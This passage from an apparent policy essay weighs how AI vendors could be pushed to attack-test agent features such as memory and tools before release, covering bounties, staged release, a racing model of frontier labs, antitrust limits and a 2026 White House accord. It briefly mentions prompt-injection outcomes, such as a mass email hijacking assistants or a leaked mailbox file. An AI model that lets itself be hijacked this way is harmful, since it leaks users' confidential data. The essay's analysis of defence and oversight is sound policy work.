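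Outside testers have ideas that a vendor's own staff lack, but some stay away because attacking a commercial product may break its terms of service. A vendor can promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report what they find. That promise binds only the vendor, so it wouldn't protect a researcher whose test reached a third party's server. The promise therefore works best when the vendor also supplies a test environment.

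Bounties would reach people no vendor would think to hire. Vendors could pay only for a complete attack with a defined result, such as getting a confidential file out of a test mailbox, because paying for every hostile wording would never end. At the hypothetical loss of $20,000 per leak used earlier, a $20,000 bounty covers its cost if it prevents one leak. For a vendor that bears only a tenth of the harm, the bounty would have to prevent ten leaks to cover its cost.

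Staged release limits the damage while the vendor learns how a feature can be attacked. Anthropic withheld Mythos from public use over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A vendor could similarly withhold a single feature from most customers. The mass email that would hijack about 100 of 100,000 assistants would hijack only about one if 1,000 firms had the feature. But a small group of users also attracts fewer attackers, so a trial without attacks may show only that criminals haven't tried yet. The vendor would still need to pay people to attack the feature during the trial.

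### The cost of going first

All of these measures take time or money that a competitor might save by skipping them. This further weakens the incentive to prevent harm that is hard to trace, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as already weak. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe.

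Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect. Several labs race towards much more capable AI, the winner gets a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Delay gives safety research time to reduce the hazard, a measure of catastrophe risk that adds up over time. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that lowers the total hazard by at least:

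N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If all the labs followed one rule, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent, because their order of arrival wouldn't change.

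In this model, one cautious lab achieves little on its own. If it slows almost to a stop, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule would lower that chance to about 6 percent.

Those percentages are illustrations. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence that real competition is that strong. When the starting risk is 25 percent, the reduction a racing lab demands falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. The model also concerns catastrophes, and a leaked contract doesn't ruin the vendor's rivals. The problem is worse for ordinary attacks in one respect, because the vendor doesn't share any of Mr Okafor's loss. The argument about order applies better to these attacks,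 because if every vendor has to spend four weeks attacking a new memory feature, none loses its place by doing so.

### Rules for every vendor

Vendors could agree on common tests, but cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. Gan points to US Justice Department guidance that judges qualifying joint research and standards work under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. That leaves room for a shared set of attacks and a shared way of reporting results. An agreement to test features for at least four weeks before release is probably riskier, because it controls when customers get the product. Gan argues for treating safety and pacing standards differently from deals on prices or output, but grants that the model doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

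The antitrust worry is substantive because large vendors could write a standard that they already meet but a small competitor can't afford to meet. A private agreement also needs some way to catch cheating, since a vendor that secretly skipped the tests would gain a head start over those that complied.

A government could require the tests, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem. American policy has moved towards government testing, but so far companies take part voluntarily. In May 2026 the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) describes a framework, completed that summer, that lets companies submit advanced models up to 30 days before public release. The White House hasn't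 published the framework. Critics told Fortune that the secrecy could give some companies a head start, and Nolan reports that smaller labs are unhappy. Customers can't tell whether the government's testers attack memory and tools, and a check before release would miss features added later.

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework, arguing that the government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no company can match. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal calls for risk tests, comparable reports and outside audits without stating the earlier steps they all depend on. For prompt injection, one of those steps would be an agreed test, which agent security mostly lacks. A law passed before such a test exists might require vendors to run a fixed set of old attacks. Those attacks would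 catch careless vendors, which has some value given how badly some models did in PromptArmor's test, but a competent attacker would soon find others that work.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Gan, the accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

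None of these layers specifically requires companies to test a long context window, a tool or a memory by attacking it before release. An auditor could ask for such tests as part of cybersecurity, but a company could also satisfy that description by checking whether its model helps people write malware. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so Dana might never learn which kind of test they ran.

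The joint commitment on frontier AI is voluntary and has no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

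In Gan's model, audits are of limited help because they leave each lab free to choose its speed. If every lab raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent. The accord allows for the four layers to become law later. That would make the audits compulsory, but unless the law named the features to test, the company and its auditor would still choose them.
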